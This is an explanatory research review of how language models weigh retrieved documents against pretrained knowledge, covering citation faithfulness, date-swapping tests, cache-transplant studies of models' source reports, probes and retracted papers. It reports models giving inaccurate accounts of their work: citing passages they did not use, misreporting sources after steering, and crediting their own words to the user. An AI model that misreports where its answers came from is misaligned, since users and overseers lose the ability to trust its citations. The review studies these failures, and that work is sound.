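Jeripity Venkata also tested five widely used models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first version, one false sentence came before each question. In the second, the model first answered without a document, then received the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. A further test, with 100 questions, included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. A fact counts as obscure or well known depending on how many people view its subject's Wikipedia page.

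| Model | False sentence alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

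When shown a single false sentence, the models nearly always gave the false answer. They did so less often once they had committed to an answer, especially about a well-known subject. Prompting the models to use their own knowledge had the most effect on the three commercial ones, which then almost stopped following the document. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time.

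With no document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so these figures partly reflect cases where the false sentence contradicted a wrong answer or a guess, which happened often. Still, the experiment shows that one line of the prompt can determine whether the same model takes its answer from the document or from its weights, so an agent that logs the document but not the instruction omits part of the explanation for its answer.

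Fouilhé and colleagues gave smaller open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They repeated a 2023 study with more models and more kinds of fact. Larger models kept their trained answer more often on all six kinds of fact, partly because small models know less. A model that never learned who wrote a book has no trained answer to give instead of the false author in the prompt. Of the 31 models, 17 were also clearly more likely to keep the trained answer for countries that people write about often. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern.

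The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed how often the model gave its trained answer instead of the document's by 95 percentage points. Post-training had no consistent effect. It made one family of models much more likely to keep its trained answers about capitals and another less likely. It would therefore be a mistake to say that a model generally follows documents or generally follows its pretrained knowledge.

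A model's resistance to correction also depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicts resistance better than popularity does. This is a problem for an agent, which most needs to follow a document when a fact has changed since training. Jeripity Venkata found instead that, for mostly stable facts, popularity predicted resistance and the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not. But those edits covered the whole entry, so they are a poor measure of whether one particular fact had changed.

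### Two answers inside one model

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) looked for the conflict inside the network, in the attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. It identified "memory heads", which push the output toward the trained answer, and "context heads", which push it toward the document. Both kinds are in the later layers, and the conflict arises where their signals merge. Switching off selected heads raised the use of memory by 44.0% or the use of the document by 38.5%, depending on which heads were chosen.

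Later work found the division less clear. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that one component can contribute to both the trained answer and the document's answer, which the paper calls "superposition". Fouilhé and colleagues, summarising the research, write that a head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. They also converted the intermediate numbers at each layer into probabilities for the next word, and found that the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

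So signals from both the document and the weights contribute, and one answer becomes stronger than the other late in the calculation. The model doesn't seem to choose a source first. This helps explain why an answer that both sources support may have no single origin.

### Citations that follow the answer

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant passages, puts them in the prompt and has the model cite them. A reader naturally takes each citation to mean that the model got the claim from that passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

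- The cited document is among those retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A post-rationalised citation meets the first two conditions but not the third. For example, a model draws the Space Needle's date, 1962, from its pretrained weights and then cites a page that agrees. The finished answer may be identical to one taken from the page.

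To look for this behaviour, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, appended it to a different passage, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was one that the model had judged relevant but not cited. These figures cover only the 63–70% of runs in which the phrase reappeared in the answer. Counting the other runs as ones where the citation didn't follow the phrase would lower the 57% to about 36–40%.

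Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Suppose the model writes "The Space Needle opened in Seattle in 1962" and cites a history of the tower. Khan and Bhuyan take the four consecutive words with the most letters, "Needle opened in Seattle", and add them to another retrieved passage, perhaps one about the city's ferries. If the model now cites the ferry passage for its sentence, it is following the wording, because that passage still doesn't give the date. They also checked how often the model would have cited the same passage without the added words, and in the main version of their test it never did.

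The citation moved in this way for 9.1–14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

This is good evidence that the citations are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the answers came from the weights. The model could have read Ledger's name in the article about him both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the added words are in the cartoon passage, so a model instructed to use only the passages could be following its instructions.

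They then tested three versions of the same Qwen model that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The test could have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points. This training didn't reward citing the right passage, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. However, Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages, so they can't say how these models cite when the models do the searching.

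A study of the network's internals suggests why citations can go wrong. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions with either a document that answered them or a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. They then copied activations from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

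score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "clean" is the preference with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the preference with the irrelevant one, and "patched" is the preference after copying the activations. A score of 1 means copying them fully restored the preference for a citation, and 0 means it had no effect.

The model's citations depended heavily on matching names. When the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asked for Uganda's capital, an early layer marked "Uganda" as a name that appeared in both. Changing the activation at that one word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether a model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

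Their evidence for separate processes is incomplete, because they studied only one model and didn't map how it produces its answers. The irrelevant sentences were also about other subjects, so the model could have recognised the relevant document just by matching names. An irrelevant document that names the same subject, such as one about Uganda's coffee exports, would be a harder and more informative test.

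### Changing the date in the passages

Abbas and colleagues wanted to know how often a model answers from its weights when the right passages are in its prompt. Their date-swapping test is a form of entity substitution. For the Space Needle, they would put five retrieved passages in the prompt and change 1962 to a false date throughout the passages and their titles. By default, the false date is 18 to 40 years from the true one. If the false date is 1990, a second answer of 1990 counts as contextual and one of 1962 as parametric. The test skips any question that contains the original date, such as "What did Seattle build for the 1962 fair?", because the model could copy the date from the question.

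Abbas and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers. They found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from the weights. The last two columns show how many claims of each kind carried a citation.

| Model | Claims from the weights | Of those, cited | Claims from the passages, cited |
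|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for nearly every claim, whether or not they had used it. In one example, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 1977, the true date, but still cited three of the passages. A citation from these models is therefore almost no evidence that a claim came from the passages.

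The rate rises with size within the Qwen family, though the evidence comes mostly from the smallest and largest models. The rates for the three larger models have overlapping margins of error. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is nearly twice that of a Qwen model of similar size. The largest commercial models may not have even higher rates. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted a lone false sentence almost every time, although those prompts contained one sentence instead of five passages and didn't ask for citations.

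An earlier version of the test gave higher rates because of an editing error. Abbas and colleagues had changed dates in the text of the passages but not in their titles. If a passage titled "Seattle World's Fair, 1962" had its text changed to 1990, the model could still read the true date in the title, and the test would wrongly count its answer as coming from the weights. They found the error when human checkers disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 sampled cases, 15 of them because of the unchanged titles. Correcting it cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

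Less obvious clues could still remain. If a passage mentions that the tower celebrated its sixtieth anniversary in 2022, the model can work out 1962 from the passage, and the test would count the answer as parametric. A search for the string "1962" would miss such a clue.

### The model that noticed

In about a quarter of its records, 140 cases, the largest Qwen model gave a response that the test hadn't allowed for: it reported the false date but also gave the true one and added that the source looked wrong. When the passages dated the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date and warned that the information provided might contain an error. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did this once and Llama five times.

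Abbas and colleagues count these cases as contextual because the answers do report the date in the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's parametric rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three people labelled 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the automatic label was contextual but the majority thought the answer came from the weights. Fifteen of those 18 answers had followed the passage while objecting to it.

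An answer such as "The passages give 1990, but I recall 1962" reports two dates from two sources, so labeling the whole answer with either source would lose information. An agent could instead store each date with its own label. This answer would be more useful to the agent than 1990 or 1962 alone, because it reveals the conflict. But the answer includes the recalled date only because the passage was wrong. When the passage gives the right date, the answer won't mention that the model had already learned it in pretraining.

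### Why a support check can't find the problem

Developers usually test a citation by checking whether the passage supports the claim. An entailment model reads both and estimates how likely it is that the claim follows from the passage. Such a check can catch a citation to the wrong page, but it can't catch a post-rationalised one. Its score depends only on the claim c and the document d:

support = f(c, d)

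Suppose one model gets the date "1962" from a page about the Space Needle and cites the page. Another learned the date in pretraining and cites the same page because it matches. If both models write the same sentence, the claim and the document are identical in the two cases, so an entailment model must give them the same score. Improving the entailment model cannot change this, because the cases differ in how the sentence was produced.

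Abbas and colleagues report that support checks did no better than chance at detecting which claims came from the weights. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that the checker rates a randomly chosen claim from the weights as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect checker scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Their main entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six language models. Four entailment models averaged 0.53, and checking only the cited passage didn't help.

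However, this result isn't evidence for the structural argument, although Abbas and colleagues present it that way. They ran the checks on the edited passages, where a claim from the weights gives 1962 and every passage gives 1990, so a competent checker should have caught the mismatch easily. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passage never contained the date in a claim from the weights, yet the checker rated these claims as better supported on average than the contextual ones. This shows the checkers were bad at noticing a wrong number. A better checker might score close to 1 in this experiment and still be useless on the original passages, where the claim and the passage agree.

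This limitation matters when the agent has to withdraw an unreliable source, because the model may still give exactly the same answer from its weights after the agent deletes the page.

### Resistance to a false date

Abbas and colleagues define a claim's source by how the model responds when the passage changes. But the model's answer after a false date is inserted reveals the source of its original answer only if the false date doesn't also change how the model treats the passages. The table shows how often the model follows the changed passage, depending on the size of the change, with a possible false date for the Space Needle in each row.

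| Possible false date | Distance from the true date | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 1990 | 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 1812 | 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that reads 1812 has good reason to reject it and give its second answer, 1962, from its weights. But in the first run the passages gave 1962, so the model had no reason to reject them and may well have used them. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible evidence, and they treat the result for the smallest change as the best approximation of what they want to measure. For these two models, 4.6% and 8.5% are therefore better estimates than the headline figures.

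The opposite error is also possible. A model might take 1962 from its weights when the passages agree, but defer to the passages when they give 1990. The test would then wrongly classify the claim as contextual. The prompt also affects the result. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples of cited answers in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

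The test is also limited to answers containing a number that appears in the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers qualified, compared with 16.5% and 21.8% in two other question sets, where the tests found only four and three claims from the weights, respectively. Even on ASQA, 19–24% of the records remained undecided. The models were all open and had at most 14 billion parameters, because the researchers also wanted to study token probabilities that aren't available from closed models. The substitution test itself needs only the answers, so anyone could try it on a larger commercial model.

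### Knowing the date and using it

The researchers also compared ten ways to tell, without editing the passages, which claims came from the weights. Removing a passage and measuring how much less likely the claim became worked poorly, with average AUROC scores of about 0.6. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the exact position of the date with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

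One of these methods uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p · ln p, with the sum running over the possible tokens

The detector treats a small fall in entropy as a sign that the claim came from the weights. As an invented example, suppose each year is one token and the model, without any passages, gives 1962 a probability of 0.9 and one other year 0.1, for an entropy of about 0.33. If the passages raise the probability of 1962 to 0.99, the entropy falls by only 0.27, to 0.06. For an obscure tower, the model might start with equal probabilities for 20 years, an entropy of 3.0. If the passages bring this down to 0.06 as well, the fall is 2.94.

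The weakness of this method is that the fall is small whenever the model already knows the date, even if it took the date from the page this time. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Abbas and colleagues separated the claims according to whether the model could produce the value with no passages:

| Without passages, the model | Claims | Came from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce the value | 220 | 13.2% |
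| Could not produce the value | 205 | 2.9% |

Claims were more than four times as likely to come from the weights when the model knew the value. But the model followed the edited passages in 191 of the 220 cases where it knew the value. Among those 220 claims, the detector's score fell to 0.65. Measurements taken with the passages in the prompt were no better than guessing. All of these measures used the model's output probabilities, so they don't show whether its internal state would reveal more.

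The detector isn't accurate enough to put warnings on citations either. If missing a claim from the weights does c times as much harm as wrongly flagging a sound citation, a warning is worthwhile only when

precision > 1 / (1 + c)

where precision is the share of flagged claims that really came from the weights. If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half of the warnings must be right, and the best result was 45%. A false warning only makes a reader check a good citation, so a designer could reasonably treat a missed claim as three times worse. The threshold is then 25%, and warnings reduced the total cost of errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model but by at most 7% for any of the others.

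For an important belief, an agent could instead run the substitution test itself, which takes one more answer from the model. Before saving the date of the Space Needle, it would change 1962 to 1965 in its copy of the page and run the question again. If the answer changed to 1965, the agent could record that the page can determine the answer. If the answer stayed at 1962, the agent could still keep the page as a supporting source but shouldn't record it as the origin of the belief. Wallat and colleagues propose that a model in this position should cite itself or give no citation.

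## Asking the model, or reading its internal state, to learn where an answer came from

The substitution test requires an extra answer for every belief and a page with a detail that the agent can change. The agent could more simply ask its model where the last answer came from. The reply, called a source report, is worth recording only if it depends on how the model produced the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering models' internal state after they answered a question and before they were asked for the source.

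### What a model stores while it answers

A language model has to draw on earlier tokens whenever it processes a new one. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key k and a value v. For a new token it also computes a query q, compares the query with the keys, and takes a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ aᵢ · vᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here i runs over the tokens so far, d is the length of a key, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. A token's key affects how much attention it gets, and its value is what it contributes. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them for reuse in the key-value cache.

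The cache entry for each word also reflects the text before it. Suppose a prompt contains a document followed by the question "What year does the Space Needle date from?" The model computes the question's entries after reading the document, so they differ depending on whether the document was about the tower or about snow. Experimenters can therefore change the stored entries without changing any words in the prompt.

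### Three ways to produce a source report

Afendulev and colleagues started from 155 simple facts, such as national capitals and the authors of books, and wrote several one-sentence documents of equal length for each. They told the model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge. After the answer, they asked whether the source was the document ("context") or the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). For the capital of France, the expected results were:

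| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers tested two OLMo and two Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only the runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. They kept 92–100% of runs in most conditions, but 81–82% for the smallest model with irrelevant facts, mainly because it sometimes refused to answer.

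They considered three explanations for the reports:

- The model rereads the document when asked for the source.
- The model judges the answer against its own knowledge. It believes that the capital is Paris, so "Tokyo" must have come from the document.
- The model reads a trace in the cache, left there while it was answering.

To test the first explanation, they deleted the document's cache entries after the answer, or replaced them with another document's. No report changed in any of the four models. A model that had read "Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" when the only document left was about Canada. It could quote the new document on request, so the replacement was readable. Inserting a document that said "Paris" after a model had answered "Paris" from its weights never changed the report to "context" either.

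Next they paired runs that had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents. They copied the cached question and answer from one run into the other without changing the other run's document. Every report then matched the run that supplied the cache, in all four models and in both directions. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. Checking the answer against the model's knowledge can't explain this result, because "Paris" agreed with that knowledge equally well before and after the copying.

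The third explanation therefore fits best, although rereading and judging could still help form the trace. The pattern held almost completely for longer Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2–100% of reports followed the transplanted cache.

### Reversing the report

Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the cache that mattered. They averaged the values for questions and answers that followed a supporting document, subtracted the average for those that followed an irrelevant one, and called the difference d. Adding or subtracting a multiple of d changes the stored values V:

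V′ = V ± α · d

They computed d from some kinds of fact and tested it on other kinds. With α set to 3, this steering reversed 98.9–100% of reports in the two smaller models, the only ones they steered. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

In one condition, the document contained the answer "Tokyo", and the model had given that answer. After steering, the model could still repeat its answer and quote the document word for word, but it reported that the answer came from its own knowledge. A model's report of where its answer came from can therefore be wrong even when the evidence against it is in the prompt.

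Steering at α = 3 is a large push. At α = 1, the average natural difference, it reversed between none and 43% of the reports, depending on the model and document. A second experiment used only differences that occur naturally. If u is the direction of d scaled to length 1, the researchers replaced the component of the recipient's value vector along u with the donor's:

v′ = v_R − ⟨v_R, u⟩u + ⟨v_D, u⟩u

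Here v_R and v_D come from the recipient and donor runs, and ⟨v, u⟩ is the size of v's component along u. If v_R is (3, 5), v_D is (−2, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (−2, 5). Transplanting this one component per layer, with a similar change to the keys, reversed 97.9% of the small OLMo model's reports and 100% of the small Qwen model's. Transplanting everything except that component reversed 1.1% and 0%, respectively.

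### Available or used

None of this shows that source reports are generally accurate, and Afendulev and colleagues don't claim it does. They discarded runs with unexpected reports, asked the source question in only one wording, and used short, artificial documents in most of their tests. They also leave open whether the trace records that the document contained an answer, that the model used it, or both.

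When a document names Paris as the capital, a model that also learned this in pretraining may answer from either source. The researchers expected the report to be "context", but they had no independent evidence that the answer came from the document. This uncertainty largely determines how useful a source report is to an agent. The agent's software has already logged that a page about the Space Needle was in the prompt, so if the trace records only that a relevant page was available, the report adds almost nothing.

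In three of the four models, transplanting the cached question alone changed 75–100% of the reports, while transplanting the answer alone changed at most 3%. Most of the trace therefore existed before the model had written its answer. This points towards mere availability, though not decisively, because a model may already be retrieving the answer by the end of the question.

Another result suggests that the direction tracks which source the model uses. Steering the small models away from the document while they were answering switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the remembered fact, even though the prompt told them to follow the document. Steering towards the document, against the opposite instruction, switched 85% and 73%. The same direction therefore affects both which source supplies the answer and which source the model later reports. But making a document seem more relevant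 would also have both effects, so it is still unclear whether the direction tracks use or relevance.

The date-swapping test could help determine whether a model's reports track the source it used or only what was available to it. If the model reported "context" as often for answers that stayed the same after the swap as for answers that changed, its reports would be tracking what was available.

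An agent that asks the model for a source should do so as soon as the model answers. If the agent's software saves the answer as text and later puts it in a new prompt without the page the model had read, the model will compute new cache entries that hold no trace of that page. It will then have to infer the source some other way.

Research on other kinds of self-report gives some reasons for caution. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. Source reports seem less generic, since they change with the state of a particular run. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes a closer precedent. When experimenters put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a Claude model's reply, the model usually described the word as an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intended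 if they had also planted the concept in its earlier activations. The model's judgment evidently drew on its earlier state, but that state could be false.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions, reference and causation, for treating a machine's self-report as evidence. The transplants are strong evidence of causation, because the transplanted internal state changes the report. Reference is less certain, because nobody yet knows whether that state represents that the model used a document or only that the document was present.

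### Training a probe on answers with a known source

Instead of asking the model where an answer came from, an agent's owner could read the model's internal state with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. To train a probe, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset of these, AttriWiki, by making only one source available for each answer.

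They began with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and chose up to three names from each passage. They then used three differently worded prompts to test whether the model could produce each name without being shown it. They counted a name as known if any of the prompts succeeded.

Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence that a particular name would complete. If the target model knew the name, another language model removed every mention of it from the passage, so the target model had to recall it. For example, a model that knows the Space Needle might see a passage about Seattle without the tower's name, followed by "The observation tower is called". When the target model didn't know the name, the passage kept it and omitted a different one, so the model had to read the answer from the passage. Unlike the date-swapping test, this method doesn't need a false document.

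The main probe mixes the activations hₗ from all layers and converts the result into a probability p that the name came from the weights:

h̄ = Σ αₗ · hₗ

p = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Training determines the layer weights αₗ, the list w and the number b. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Brink and colleagues trained separate probes for three models and tested them on held-out articles. They measured performance by macro-F1, an average over the two classes that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing between equally common classes gives about 0.5.

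| What the classifier sees | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the first token of the answer | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Activations at the last token of the name | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Only the passage's text (better of two classifiers) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A small neural network did slightly better than the main probe, with a best score of 0.96. The last row shows that the passages alone give some clues about the source, probably because famous names appear in different kinds of text from obscure ones. But the activations add a lot of information.

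### Tests outside AttriWiki

Without further training, the probes were 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two other sets of questions. In one set, every question came with a paragraph that contained the answer, and the researchers had removed questions the model could answer without it. In the other, the questions came with no paragraph. A classifier that only detected whether there was a paragraph would have done just as well, so Brink and colleagues ran harder tests.

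The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights when the prompt paired a question the model could answer from its weights with an unrelated paragraph. When the unrelated paragraph contained the answer's exact words, the Llama probe's accuracy fell to 72% and the neural network's to 54%. Both classifiers had evidently learned to rely partly on words that appeared in both the prompt and the answer.

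The most informative test used prompts that contradicted what the model knew. Every prompt contained a false statement, so only the model's use of it varied. The probes scored 0.77–0.81, well below what they scored on AttriWiki but better than an earlier probe that other researchers had trained on such conflicts. They did poorly on facts about companies, which are scarce in the training data.

When the passage and the weights both supplied the right answer, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models tend to take the answer from the passage when they can, but they had no independent label showing which source the model used in these cases. In AttriWiki, the passage contained the answer in every contextual example and lacked it in every parametric one. The probe could therefore have learned to detect whether the passage contains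 the answer, regardless of whether the model used it, and the source reports have the same ambiguity.

The overall figure could still be about right, since the date-swapping test by Abbas and colleagues also gave 87% for one Qwen model when it had learned the true date. But the two methods could produce the same total while counting different answers.

Brink and colleagues also found that errors were more common when the probe indicated that the model had used the wrong source. Errors rose by up to 70% when the model needed its own knowledge but appeared to rely on an irrelevant paragraph, and by about 30% when it needed the paragraph but appeared to rely on its own knowledge. These are relative increases, so a 70% rise would raise an error rate from 20% to 34%.

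The second increase is oddly small, because a model that doesn't know a fact and ignores the paragraph should nearly always be wrong. Perhaps the probe misclassified many answers that came from the paragraph, or the automatic grading rejected many good answers from both groups. For instance, the grading marked "smaller" wrong because the reference answer was "smaller houses". The result supports using the probe to decide which answers to check, though an answer with a correct source label can still be false.

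A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but each model needs its own. Probes also need access to the model's activations, so an agent's owner can't use one on a closed model.

### What an internal signal can't show about one answer

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, concentrate on cases where the retrieved document was also in the training data. An answer that the model read and one that it recalled may then be identical. They run the model with and without the document, and at selected layers measure how far its activations move in a chosen direction v:

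shift = ⟨h_with − h_without, v⟩

By default, v is the direction in which these differences vary most across a sample of documents. A classifier then uses the shifts to predict whether the document was in the training data. Its AUROC averaged 0.84 over nine models, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Measures based on the model's output averaged 0.58.

Yu and colleagues state that this doesn't identify the source of any single answer. A model may read a page carefully even though it trained on that page. When given a page it has never seen, it may recall a date it learned elsewhere. Even if the document produces no unusual shift, the answer may have come from the weights.

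The method also may not be detecting training data. The "unseen" passages in the main test are from Wikipedia after February 2018, but all nine models came out in 2024, and their developers had probably trained them on later versions of Wikipedia. The classifier may have learned to separate older passages from newer ones. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method did no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in origin between the seen and unseen texts there, but such a difference would normally make the texts easier to tell apart.

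To connect internal signals to actual sources, they call for experiments that force a model to use one source, and for direct interventions on its internal state. AttriWiki provides such experiments, and the cache transplants are an example of such interventions. But forcing the model to use one source excludes the cases where either source could have supplied the answer. When a page and the weights both give 1962, the experimenter doesn't know which one the model used, and so can't label the answer's source.

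Even a good probe would leave much doubt about where a particular answer came from. Suppose 8.2% of claims come from the weights, as Abbas and colleagues estimated for one Qwen model, the rest come from the passages, and a probe classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Among 1,000 claims, it would correctly flag about 74 of the 82 from the weights and wrongly flag about 92 of the 918 from the passages, so fewer than half of the flagged claims would have come from the weights.

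### How people work out where they learned something

People face a similar problem with their own memories. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argued in *Source Monitoring* that people judge the source of a memory from the qualities of the experience. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, that a memory typically carries no label marking it as a dream, a thought or something seen. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds and places, while imagined ones retain more of the mental effort that produced them. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, a person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio.

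People also use plausibility to judge where a memory came from. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, someone may decide they must have read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. The same processes produce right and wrong attributions. For example, people who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing "needle", probably because they thought of the word while listening.

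The trace in a model's cache may be closer to these qualities than to a stored label, since it forms as the model processes the text. If so, the model should misreport its sources when these qualities are misleading, such as when a page looks relevant but the model didn't use it. The comparison with people is imperfect, because one component at each layer almost fully determined the models' reports, whereas people weigh many features and can reason about them deliberately.

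Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a memory test designed for people. For each pair of words, the models had to either copy the second word or invent it, then judge whether it had been supplied or was their own. When asked right after each pair, they identified their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified 66% of the supplied words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%.

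Without feedback, the models recognised only 38% of their own words and more often attributed them to the user. In the delayed test, their confidence didn't indicate whether they were right. An agent with this bias could record its own guess about the Space Needle as something the user had said. The software's log of who wrote each word is more reliable than the model's recollection.

Source amnesia is a closer human parallel to pretrained knowledge. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) studied people who could recall a fact they had recently heard without remembering the occasion. One of two experimenters read them invented statements about various people, and the study later tested whether they remembered both the statement and its source. Healthy people can also know a fact without remembering the occasion, as *Who Said What?* notes and as Sally did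 in Goldman's example.

### Which document the weights learned from

Source reports and AttriWiki's probes can attribute an answer only to the prompt or to the weights. That choice can be too coarse, because an answer may combine a date the model read with one it recalled. Brink and colleagues acknowledge that their probe performs poorly when an answer has no single name to examine.

At best, either method can show that a belief came from pretraining, but not which training document it came from. A model would answer "knowledge" whether it had learned 1962 from a city archive or an anonymous forum, or had guessed it, and the probe would put all three cases in the same class. The experiments give the probe no examples that distinguish one training document from another, and the cached trace forms while the model answers, after training has ended.

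## What happens when a source is withdrawn: retracted papers and stale memories

An agent may know that a belief came from pretraining without knowing what event should make it drop the belief. Retracted papers are a good test case because journals publish retraction notices that anyone can look up. A retraction doesn't always mean the finding is false. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, counted the reasons given for about 12,650 retractions. Errors or unreliable results were among the reasons for 27% and plagiarism for 11%, and a plagiarised result may still be right. Like the loss of a justification in Doyle's system, a retraction removes one support for a claim, which may have others.

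### Answers from memory

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected or had drawn serious criticism. The researchers sent each title and abstract to ChatGPT 4o-mini 30 times and asked it to grade the research by the standards of Britain's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average grade fell between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The model's training cutoff doesn't explain this, since only eight papers first drew serious criticism after that date.

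The researchers also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts. Those papers averaged just over 1 on a scale that runs to 4. The notices in the prompt may have lowered the model's grades, but so could the missing abstracts.

In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers supported the claim at least in part, and only 1.1% described it as false. The model's answers supported the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The two-thirds figure is not an error rate, because some of the other claims may be true and the study had no comparison set from sound papers.

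Neither test asked the model whether a paper had been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models running offline that question about 161 of the same papers. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 12%. The prompt told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many replies said only that the text didn't mention a retraction. The models might have answered correctly more often if the prompt had asked for anything they knew about the paper.

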